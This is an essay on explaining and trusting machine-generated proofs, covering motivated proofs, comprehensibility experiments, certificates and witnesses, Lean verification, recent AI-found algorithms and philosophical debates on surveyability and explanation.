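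Even one small logical step can make a machine's proof harder to read. Fermat's little theorem says that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. To find the remainder when 3⁹⁹⁶ is divided by 997, a mathematician notes that 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of it, and concludes that the remainder is 1. A conventional prover might first derive the statement "if 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of 997, then 3⁹⁹⁷⁻¹ leaves remainder 1", which no person would bother to write. A program could omit all such statements, but then other proofs would rely on facts that the reader last saw many lines earlier.

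The program therefore had to work in a human way from the start, and this limited its power. Existing automatic provers can solve every problem it solves, and it does not offer the formal guarantee of a machine-checked proof. Users also have to tailor the library to each problem, because if the library contains too many results, the program might prove that the sine function is continuous from the more advanced fact that it is differentiable.

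A referee's test problem about closed sets shows how much the program's proofs depend on its library of facts. The default library lacked the facts needed about sequences. After its makers added one rule, the program found a proof, but it laboriously re-proved that continuous functions preserve limits. When they added that fact too, the proof became short and natural. Much of the output's clarity thus came from human judgement about what readers already know.

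In 2013 Ganesalingam and Gowers tested the program's proofs on readers of Gowers's blog. They asked an undergraduate and a doctoral student to write proofs for five problems that the program had solved, without telling them why. They then posted all fifteen proofs, with the three for each problem in random order, and invited readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. The post did not mention a computer, and no reader said they suspected one. On most problems, readers preferred the human proofs.

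A second post explained that a program had written one of the proofs of each theorem and asked readers to vote on which one. About half of the voters chose correctly, and slightly under half of those who did said they were certain. The share of correct votes ranged from 43% to 61% across the problems, while a random choice among the three proofs would be right a third of the time. The program ended every proof with "we are done", which gave attentive readers a clue.

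The votes measure how closely the text resembles human writing, which is a kind of plausibility. Nobody tested whether readers understood the theorems better or could prove similar ones afterwards. The comments on the first post are a bigger problem for the idea of motivated proof, because readers disliked the way the program spelled out how it arrived at values such as the smaller of η and θ, which is what a motivated proof is supposed to explain. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to offer two kinds of text, a conventional proof and a fuller account of its discovery. That seems sensible, since someone checking a result needs less explanation than someone learning how to find one.

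### Which known results may come to mind

Even if a program is banned from inserting new terms, it can still surprise the reader with what it takes from the library. *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022) illustrates this with the Baire category theorem. By this theorem, if each condition in an infinite list holds on an open, dense set of points in a suitable space, then some point satisfies all the conditions. A dense set has points arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A proof might introduce the theorem without warning and then find that everything fits. Or it might make a series of aimless-looking deductions that happen to produce open, dense sets. Every move would be of a permitted type, but the reader would still be mystified.

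Gowers describes how an experienced mathematician might come to think of the Baire theorem. The mathematician wants a single x that satisfies condition n for every n. Finding a different x for each n is often easy, but it proves less. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all of them. The mathematician has learned from experience that a single x may exist if each condition holds for "almost all" x in some sense, and the Baire theorem provides one such sense.

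He proposes storing this rule of thumb in the library as a formal statement. One objection is that anyone could then justify any step by adding a suitable principle. He replies that an undergraduate who asked how anybody thought of using the theorem would find the explanation convincing. He may well be right, but his reply relies on a reader's reaction, which the formal rule was meant to replace.

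He tentatively counts the use of a library result as motivated if the program was looking for a particular feature, such as a match for a term already present, and exactly one result in the library would provide it. If two or three would, he suggests that the software identify them to the user only by randomly assigned numbers, so that the user can't choose by drawing on knowledge the program lacks. He concedes that motivating every move in advance may be unrealistic, and would allow a little search if one branch soon leads to a clear improvement.

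### Whether expertise can be written down

The knowledge behind such choices may not fit into any readable set of rules. Zhangir Azerbayev, in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), calls an algorithm illegible if it is so complicated that people would have little hope of discovering it and writing it down. In vision, speech and board games, programmers who wrote rules by hand kept finding cases their rules did not cover, while learned systems succeeded.

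Azerbayev expects the human method of finding proofs to be illegible too, for two reasons. First, playing Go well seems to need an illegible algorithm, and the possible routes to proofs of interesting theorems are probably more complicated than the possible games of Go. Second, if mathematicians could state their method, they would teach it directly, but students still learn to prove theorems mainly by doing exercises. Books such as Pólya's *How to Solve It* have not led to steadily more detailed accounts of how the best mathematicians work. Azerbayev nevertheless thinks that studying what makes proofs findable would be very fruitful, and doubts only that it would produce a prover as good as a person.

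Gowers had already granted part of this in his announcement. He accepted that learned systems do better at tasks such as telling cats from dogs, and suggested that human-style rules could narrow the next move to a few options and leave a learned system to choose among them. After further advances in AI, he still defended the study of human methods, but "more tentatively", in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*

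Azerbayev's forecast about provers has held up well. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, August 2026) discusses ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved with learned systems. One was a question in Ramsey theory that Gowers had not necessarily expected to see settled in his lifetime.

Machines may find proofs differently from people, so the success of learned systems does not prove that human methods cannot be understood. Gowers guesses that language models, which know a great deal of mathematics, can quickly try many ideas until one works, whereas people explore a problem more deeply until they see the solution. A proof's steps can follow a rule even if nobody can say how the prover chose them. The proof about open sets would be just as easy to follow if a neural network had chosen each step.

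### A database of motivated proofs

Gowers's current project depends on separating the steps of a proof from the way someone chose them. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers announced in September 2025 a public collection of "structured motivated proofs", with a target of about 1,000 entries within two years. Contributors will build each proof in an interface that does not let them type. They can select expressions on the screen, choose from short menus, and accept or reject suggestions. If they need an object with a certain property, they must generate it from what is already there or try an obvious candidate, such as the smallest or simplest one. In March 2026 Gowers described a working prototype, built mainly by his group member Anand Tadipatri, as "very preliminary".

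The software also has to decide which library results are obvious enough to use. Gowers counts a result as obvious if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions in reply to a prompt that does not give it away. For example, he told ChatGPT that he had a function f from the real numbers to the real numbers and wanted to prove that f(z) = 1 for some z. Its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values.

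This measures what is obvious to the model, which may not be obvious to people. As models improve, their first suggestions may include results that few people would have thought of. Gowers recognises that a model could suggest something far from obvious that happens to work, and he plans to pay moderators to look for such cases. The standard of obviousness therefore depends on a network that nobody can read and on the moderators' judgement.

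A structured motivated proof also does not record how anyone found the result. Gowers decided against collecting personal accounts of discovery, partly because people can forget where an idea came from within seconds. Contributors may already know the whole proof when they work out a path to it. The path shows how somebody could have found the proof, and it can be an excellent explanation of the mathematics. But it may be no more faithful as a report of the discoverer's own thinking than the look-up program's three lines.

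The project also aims to give AI systems better training data. In 2025 Gowers predicted that language models trained on ordinary papers would level off and struggle with research problems, because such papers encourage them to guess an object and then check it. The results of August 2026 contradict that prediction, which weakens this reason for building the database. The database is still just as useful to people who want to learn how to find proofs.

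### Testing the reader

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for programs that learn from examples. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, for instance as rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. Most modern machine learning is designed to meet only the weak criterion.

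For decades nobody showed that a program met the ultra-strong criterion, because there was no accepted way to measure whether a person had understood a rule. In 2018 researchers in inductive logic programming, a field that builds programs that learn logical rules from examples, proposed a measure based on school reading tests. They defined the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases after studying P briefly and without seeing it again.

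Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the rules that a learning program M derives from them. C(S, E) is the average accuracy of people who have studied only the examples, and C(S, M(E)) is the average accuracy of people who have studied the rules. M meets the ultra-strong criterion if C(S, M(E)) is higher than C(S, E).

The researchers first investigated what makes rules easy to follow. They showed students a family tree and four short programs, which defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor" but used the name p for all of them. One version of the grandparent program amounts to this:

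- X is a p of Y if X is a p1 of some Z and Z is a p1 of Y.
- X is a p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.

The helper term p1 means "parent". Without it, the program needs a separate rule for each of the four combinations of father and mother. In half the conditions, the researchers also replaced "father" and "mother" with meaningless names. The students were at the University of Osnabrück and had all taken a course in Prolog, the programming language used in the test.

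The researchers analysed the results of 78 of the 87 students who took part. Students who could say what a program meant answered more of the seven questions about it correctly, though success with the questions may also have helped them work out the meaning. Helper terms made no general difference. They had a borderline effect (p = 0.09) on the great-grandparent program, which they shorten most, but only when the other names were meaningless and the students answered the questions before trying to name the program. The ancestor program, which is short but refers to itself, was the hardest, and only 32 students named it correctly. A program's length is therefore an unreliable guide to how well people will understand it.

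The experiment was easier than the definition implies because each program appeared again alongside the first question. The scores therefore partly reflect how well people can apply a rule they can see.

The second experiment, with 43 students, tested the ultra-strong criterion itself. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry and asked which combinations of substances were "exothermic". One group of 22 began with examples only. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

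This was the first demonstration that a learning program could meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The improvement is large, but the students started from a very low average of 1.76. Guessing at the five true-or-false questions alone would give an average of 2.5, so many students had probably given up. They also had a good background in logic and Prolog, so the result may not extend to people without one.

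The test also doesn't check how the machine reaches its answers. The look-up program would pass even though it never carries out the steps it prints, because someone could learn Euclid's method from those three lines and apply it to new pairs of numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations by their effect on people's decisions applies here too. Metagol avoids the problem because it classifies new cases with the same rules it prints. The test does exclude the lucky rule, since anyone who learned to subtract and then divide by 5 would soon get wrong answers.

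### Explanations that harm

Correct rules can also make people perform worse. The computer scientist Lun Ai and some of the same researchers compared people who taught themselves a simple two-player game with people who also received machine-learned rules. The team proposed that such rules help only if they fall within a "cognitive window", which has two limits.

The first limit is on the number of possible programs. Suppose each rule follows one of m templates, each with a conclusion and at most j conditions, and p terms are available to fill these places. There are then at most m × pʲ⁺¹ possible rules, and at most (m × pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ possible programs of n rules. For example, two templates, two conditions and three terms give at most 54 rules and 2,916 programs of two rules. If people can take in at most n rules, the limit is (m × pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ, and a program from a larger set of possibilities is likely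 to harm their performance.

The second limit is the mental effort of carrying out the program. If following the rules takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with what people already know, the rules should bring no benefit.

The trials supported the proposal. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given rules within the window did significantly better and those given rules outside it did significantly worse. Both limits depend on the readers, so nobody can tell from a program alone whether it will be a good explanation.

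In a later study, Ai and others taught beginners merge sort, a method that splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. To merge the lists 2, 7 and 3, 5, for example, a person repeatedly takes the smaller of the two numbers at the front, which gives 2, 3, 5, 7. People understood more when they learned the concepts in order of increasing difficulty, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Machine-learned explanations helped people adapt their strategies and perform better.

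### Learning from a neural network

All these experiments used rules that a machine already had in symbolic form. A neural network has no such rules to show people, but they may still be able to learn from it. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for unfamiliar chess ideas in AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing against itself. They represented each idea as a direction in the space of the network's internal states. They kept the ideas that were not typical of human play and that another network could learn from example positions.

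Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions, and all four did better than at the start. With so few players and no comparison group, practice could account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned from moves and lines of play, without being told the idea in words. They may have gained a skill that neither they nor AlphaZero's developers could write out as rules.

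## Certificates and machine-checked proofs in place of readable steps

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had to learn something from it because they wanted to play better. Someone who only needs a correct answer doesn't have to learn from the machine if there is another way to catch mistakes. One way is a certificate, which is extra output that makes the result easy to check even if the machine's method is hidden.

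### Output, witness and checker

A user who gives an ordinary program an input x and receives an output y cannot tell from y alone whether it is correct. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs that also return a certificate, or witness, w. A person or a second program then examines x, y and w, and accepts y only if w proves that it is the correct output for x.

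For the numbers 48 and 18, the output is their greatest common divisor, 6, and the witness is the pair (−1, 3). The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. Euclid's algorithm yields the witness with little extra work. Its first step gives 12 = 48 − 2 × 18 and its second gives 6 = 18 − 12, so 6 = 3 × 18 − 48.

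The check does not depend on how the program found the 6. Even the lucky rule would be safe to use if each answer came with a valid witness. The rule wrongly gives 2 for 20 and 10, but that answer has no valid witness, because 20s + 10t is a multiple of 10 for all whole numbers s and t. The user would therefore reject the 2 and still need an answer.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn points out that the owner of a program can keep it secret and publish only the checker. Users need to understand the checker and why a valid witness guarantees a correct output. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues write in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that a checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm whose results it checks, so it is easier to prove correct.

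Some problems need one kind of witness for "yes" and another for "no". Mehlhorn gives the example of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that linked points always differ. The witness for "yes" is such a colouring, and the witness for "no" is a loop with an odd number of links, such as a triangle. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so the last point would get the same colour as the first, which it is linked to.

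Finding a witness can be far harder than checking one. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A checker given 300 names only has to look up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. The P versus NP question is whether problems with easily checked witnesses can always be solved quickly. Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

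A certificate for a "no" answer can be enormous. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a record-length computer proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². For n = 7,824 the answer is yes, and a list that assigns each number to a group is enough to confirm it. For n = 7,825 the answer is no, and their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A simple program can check both the list and the proof, but the proof is too long for any person to read.

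Like the computability condition, certificates require an exact standard of correctness, which decisions about loans usually lack.

### Checking whole proofs with Lean

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, extends the idea to whole proofs. The output is a theorem, the witness is a proof written in Lean, and the checker is a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. People rarely write out these steps themselves, and instead write short commands that generate them or leave the whole task to a language model. Neither the commands nor the model has to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

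Proofs in ordinary prose have no such shortcut. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. Suppose a company wants to prove that its program for the greatest common divisor is correct, but its formal statement requires only that the output divide both inputs. A program that always outputs 1 satisfies this statement, and Lean would accept the proof. This error is easy to see, but in advanced mathematics a statement may rest on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

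How hard a step is to prove in Lean is also a poor guide to its importance. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof about randomized algorithms whose difficult part is an argument about probabilities. Claude, Anthropic's language model, formalized that part without much trouble. The proof also requires that a computer can quickly compare strings of bits and combine the results with "or". Fortnow had left this out of an earlier account as too obvious, but proving it in Lean for a Turing machine is very complicated. A reader of the Lean version could spend most of their time on the part with the fewest ideas.

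Checking every step of a proof also does not reveal why the result holds. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma. When he began to present the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He came to understand the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

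### Searching for programs

Checking also lets researchers search with an unreliable machine. Duede and Davey describe a search for large cap sets by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023. In eight dimensions, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A language model wrote short programs to construct such collections, and a scoring program ran them and measured the results. The system stored the programs that worked and prompted the model with some of them to write another. It eventually produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

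For any two points, exactly one third point would break the rule, so a checker only has to compute that point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirm that it is not in the set. Because this check rejects invalid sets, most of the model's suggestions can be useless without doing harm.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies this method to longer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scoring function. Language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each new version and includes the better ones in later prompts.

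AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. The saving matters because each "number" can be a large block of a bigger matrix, and multiplying blocks takes much longer than adding them.

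A smaller trick of the same kind shows what a reader can learn from such a method. Multiplying a + bi by c + di normally takes four multiplications: ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough:

p = c(a + b)
q = a(d − c)
r = b(c + d)

The real part of the answer is p − r and the imaginary part is p + q. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the brackets, but the expansion doesn't show how to come up with p, q and r. For the 48 products, the same check involves 4,096 coefficients, because the two matrices and the answer have 16 entries each, but a computer finishes it almost instantly.

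The 48-product method is an algorithm in Knuth's full sense, and a person could carry it out with pencil and paper. AlphaEvolve found it indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods through many small numerical adjustments. The program is ordinary code, with readable instructions for adding random noise and for pushing values towards whole and half numbers. Only the language models that proposed the edits are opaque. People could also work with the resulting method, and within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a version that uses no complex numbers.

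### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

Since then, AI systems have found general algorithms, along with proofs that the algorithms work. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists some of the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. One gives a way to multiply n × n matrices in about n²·²⁵ steps, with a proof in Lean. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a new algorithm for 3-SAT.

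A 3-SAT problem is a formula such as (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w). Each bracket, called a clause, contains at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

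As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose main factor is 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the choices that satisfy the formula.

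The number of satisfying assignments can be written as a sum of products. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause gets a small table that has a 1 for every setting of its variables that satisfies it and a 0 for the rest. For any assignment, the product of the matching table entries is 1 if all clauses are true and 0 otherwise. Adding these products over all 2ⁿ assignments gives the count.

Reorganizing the sum can save work. If 20 variables split into two sets of ten and no clause contains variables from both, a program can count each part separately and multiply the results. That takes 2 × 1,024 trials instead of 1,048,576. But in most formulas, the parts share variables.

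Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, outline how both new algorithms handle this in a slightly more general counting problem. They first give each occurrence of a variable its own copy and add tests that the copies agree. For copies y and y′, the test can be 1 − y − y′ + 2yy′, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The two algorithms then proceed differently:

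- Anthropic's algorithm gathers the clauses into clusters and multiplies the tables within each cluster. The clusters form a network linked by the remaining equality tests, and a recursive procedure computes the sum over that network.
- OpenAI's algorithm turns each table into a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomials at carefully designed fractions instead of only at 0 and 1, and recovers the exact count from the results by interpolation, much as two points determine a straight line.

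Anthropic has published only a short account of how its model found the algorithm, and it leaves out which ideas the model tried and why it kept this one. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

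OpenAI had also offered "a model's narration of its thinking process" with each of ten earlier solutions, according to its announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Such a narration could be as helpful as one of Gowers's motivated proofs without being faithful to the computation.

By October 28, two days after OpenAI announced the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker time bound. Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that needs no outside results. In their statement on AI, which Cook (2026) reproduces in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they credit themselves with the main ideas but call ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

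Reading the original paper also revealed when its algorithm starts to do anything new, which the main theorem leaves out. Szeider worked this out from the paper's parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and found that the algorithm tries all the possibilities for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer will ever hold a formula large enough to benefit. The theorem is still true, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit. Szeider also compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though with a slightly weaker time bound.

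Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT programs. The algorithm's running time is so close to exponential that many theorems about the hardness of other problems still hold in a slightly weaker form, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows.

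### Checking a count by asking questions

A Lean proof that an algorithm is correct does not guarantee that a particular run gave the right answer, since a flipped bit can still change the result. A certificate for each answer would solve this problem. If a formula can be satisfied, for example, the certificate is a choice of values that satisfies it. But Goenka and Jhanwar note that nobody knows a short certificate for the number of satisfying choices.

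An interactive proof can take the place of readable steps. A verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions, and will almost certainly catch the prover if its claim is false. For example, the claim might be that the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 for those three assignments and 0 for the fourth, so the prover can instead claim that the polynomial's four values add up to 3.

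1. The prover adds the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since x + 1 is then 6, the prover now has to justify 6. It sends the polynomial with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
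3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets 5 − 4 × 7 = −23. It then puts both numbers into the original polynomial and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims the count is 4. It must first send a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the line cannot be x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once. Unless the verifier picks the meeting point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the second step, and the last comparison will probably expose it. The full protocol does all its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p. With m clauses, a false count passes with probability at most 3m/p.

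The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the size of the formula. The prover used to need about 2ⁿ steps, but Goenka and Jhanwar show that the new counting methods reduce this to a subexponential number when there are few clauses per variable. The verifier ends up almost certain of the count but learns nothing about why it is correct. A record of the exchange alone cannot give anyone else the same confidence, because a reader has to trust that the questions were random.

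### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in length. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports computer checks that confirmed both versions.

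Reading the longer version at five seconds a line, eight hours every day, would take about eight years. The shorter one would take about two weeks, though five seconds is rarely long enough to understand a line. Lean's check gives equally good grounds for believing the theorem in either case, so people who only want a proof that passes it have no reason to look for the shorter one.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

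Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can check each step. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1977, philosophers began to argue about whether proofs have to be surveyable. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, and the computer took more than a month to work through them.

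As Duede and Davey recount, Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly an experimental science. He held that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs usually give true results, and that only experience can support this premise, just as only experience can show that a thermometer works.

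Tyler Burge disagreed and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician partway through a proof can rely on the memory of having established an earlier result without first testing that memory, and the grounds for the result are still the original reasoning. Burge held that Appel and Haken's program likewise did their own reasoning for them, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have named the case it was working on and the rule it was applying. Evidence of a malfunction would have undermined their conclusion, but they did not need to rule one out beforehand.

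Duede and Davey agree with Burge, but they do not extend the argument to neural networks, just as they do not extend it to the genius whom nobody can follow. Even if a network had never made a mistake about whether a graph (a set of points joined by links) can be coloured with four colours, its good track record would be the only reason to trust its approval of all 1,834 cases.

One proposal is to attach a transparent proof-checker to an opaque system. The system's proof may be too long for anyone to read, provided that the checker works through it as a person would and an observer can say which step it is on, such as inference 15,435. People then know the theorem through the checker, regardless of how the opaque system found the proof.

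This argument is persuasive, but sometimes a formal proof isn't needed. In Duede and Davey's simplified account of the four-colour proof, each case requires only a valid colouring, though the real cases require more. If the network printed its colourings, a program of a few lines could check them without a formal proof of each case. The network's opacity therefore matters mainly when it outputs only "yes".

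The dispute with Tymoczko is about whether evidence that computers work is part of the justification or only a background condition. In practice, both sides would stop relying on a checker if they found a fault in it. On either view, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning, because correct checking cannot establish that.

### Trust based on reliability

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) takes a more radical position and drops the demand for transparency altogether. It defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. People judge reliability from indicators outside the algorithm, including its technical performance, the scientific practice around it and its acceptance by a competent community. Scientists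 trust microscopes on similar grounds.

Fortnow makes a similar point about learning algorithms in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record.

Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify a model's result. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from people with no convictions, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not merely memorized the photographs. Durán still considers the result unjustified, because facial features alone give no reason to believe that someone is a criminal.

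That verdict seems right, but it means reliabilism depends on understanding more than it first appears to. The network passed the numerical tests, and the case against it rests on knowledge about crime and faces. Where nobody has such knowledge, an expert community would have little besides the scores to judge by.

Reliability is also a property of a method, while a certificate concerns one result. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release. Such a system can still produce a trustworthy proof, because its users can discard everything the checker rejects. Reliabilism does apply well to the checker, since most people who rely on Lean have never read the code of its kernel.

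### Understanding as the goal

Everyone in these disputes accepts that a checked theorem is true, but many mathematicians object that truth is only part of what they want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

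The 3-SAT result gives some support to both sides. People only partly understood the first paper when it appeared, yet they had simpler proofs within days, partly with the help of language models. But they had a paper to start from, and many experts wanted to read it. A result that attracts less interest may remain a verified fact that nobody can explain. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom as saying that people still had a "vital role" in digesting and improving an earlier AI proof.

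Mathematicians relied on proofs they did not understand long before AI. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous results, including the original proof of the PCP theorem. That theorem concerns proofs that a verifier can test by reading only a few random places. He trusted the authors and hoped that others had read the papers. Readers could assume that at least the authors understood the argument, which they cannot assume when a model wrote the paper.

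Universities and conferences have started to test for understanding directly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal by a group of theoretical computer scientists that hiring departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and examine how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. Fortnow doubts that written disclosures of AI use will be enough, because people will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once their careers depend on them.

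STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers, submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

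The video is evidence that the author understands the result, but it doesn't show how anyone found it. An author who learned the whole proof from a language model could explain it as well as one who discovered it, and the rules allow this because authors may use AI.

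## What people ask of each other's explanations, and how well they meet it

An author who explains a paper on video will not read out every line of the proof. The author chooses what to include, and viewers judge the result by standards that they also apply in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described four such standards, which he called maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have enough evidence for.
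- Quantity: say as much as the conversation requires, but no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about everyday explanations, and adopts the view that explaining is a kind of conversation to which Grice's maxims apply. Only the first maxim concerns truth, and it requires speakers to be honest and to have evidence for what they say. A speaker who is sincerely wrong about their own reasons may not realize they are breaking it.

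### Why Elizabeth opened the door

Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" A full list of causes would include the heat of the room, her dislike of heat, the working of her muscles, and the builder who put a door there, but people who ask the question don't want a full list. According to the research Miller reviews, they want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the thing that happened. The alternative is called the foil.

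Suppose that the room is hot, the window is stuck, the air conditioning is broken, and Elizabeth is sitting nearer the door than Michael is. The best answer depends on the foil:

| Why did Elizabeth open the door instead of ... | Good answer |
|---|---|
| leaving it closed? | She was hot. |
| opening the window? | The window is stuck. |
| letting Michael open it? | She was nearer. |
| turning on the air conditioning? | It's broken. |

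"She was hot" is true in every row, but it is a poor answer in the last row because it would explain turning on the air conditioning equally well. Each good answer gives only one of the causes.

Miller concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They compare what happened with an alternative that didn't happen (the foil), give one or two causes out of very many, and are adapted to what the listener already knows. Showing someone the whole chain of causes behind a decision therefore doesn't explain it to them. By this standard, a complete and accurate log of a neural network's run could be used to produce an explanation, but is not itself one.

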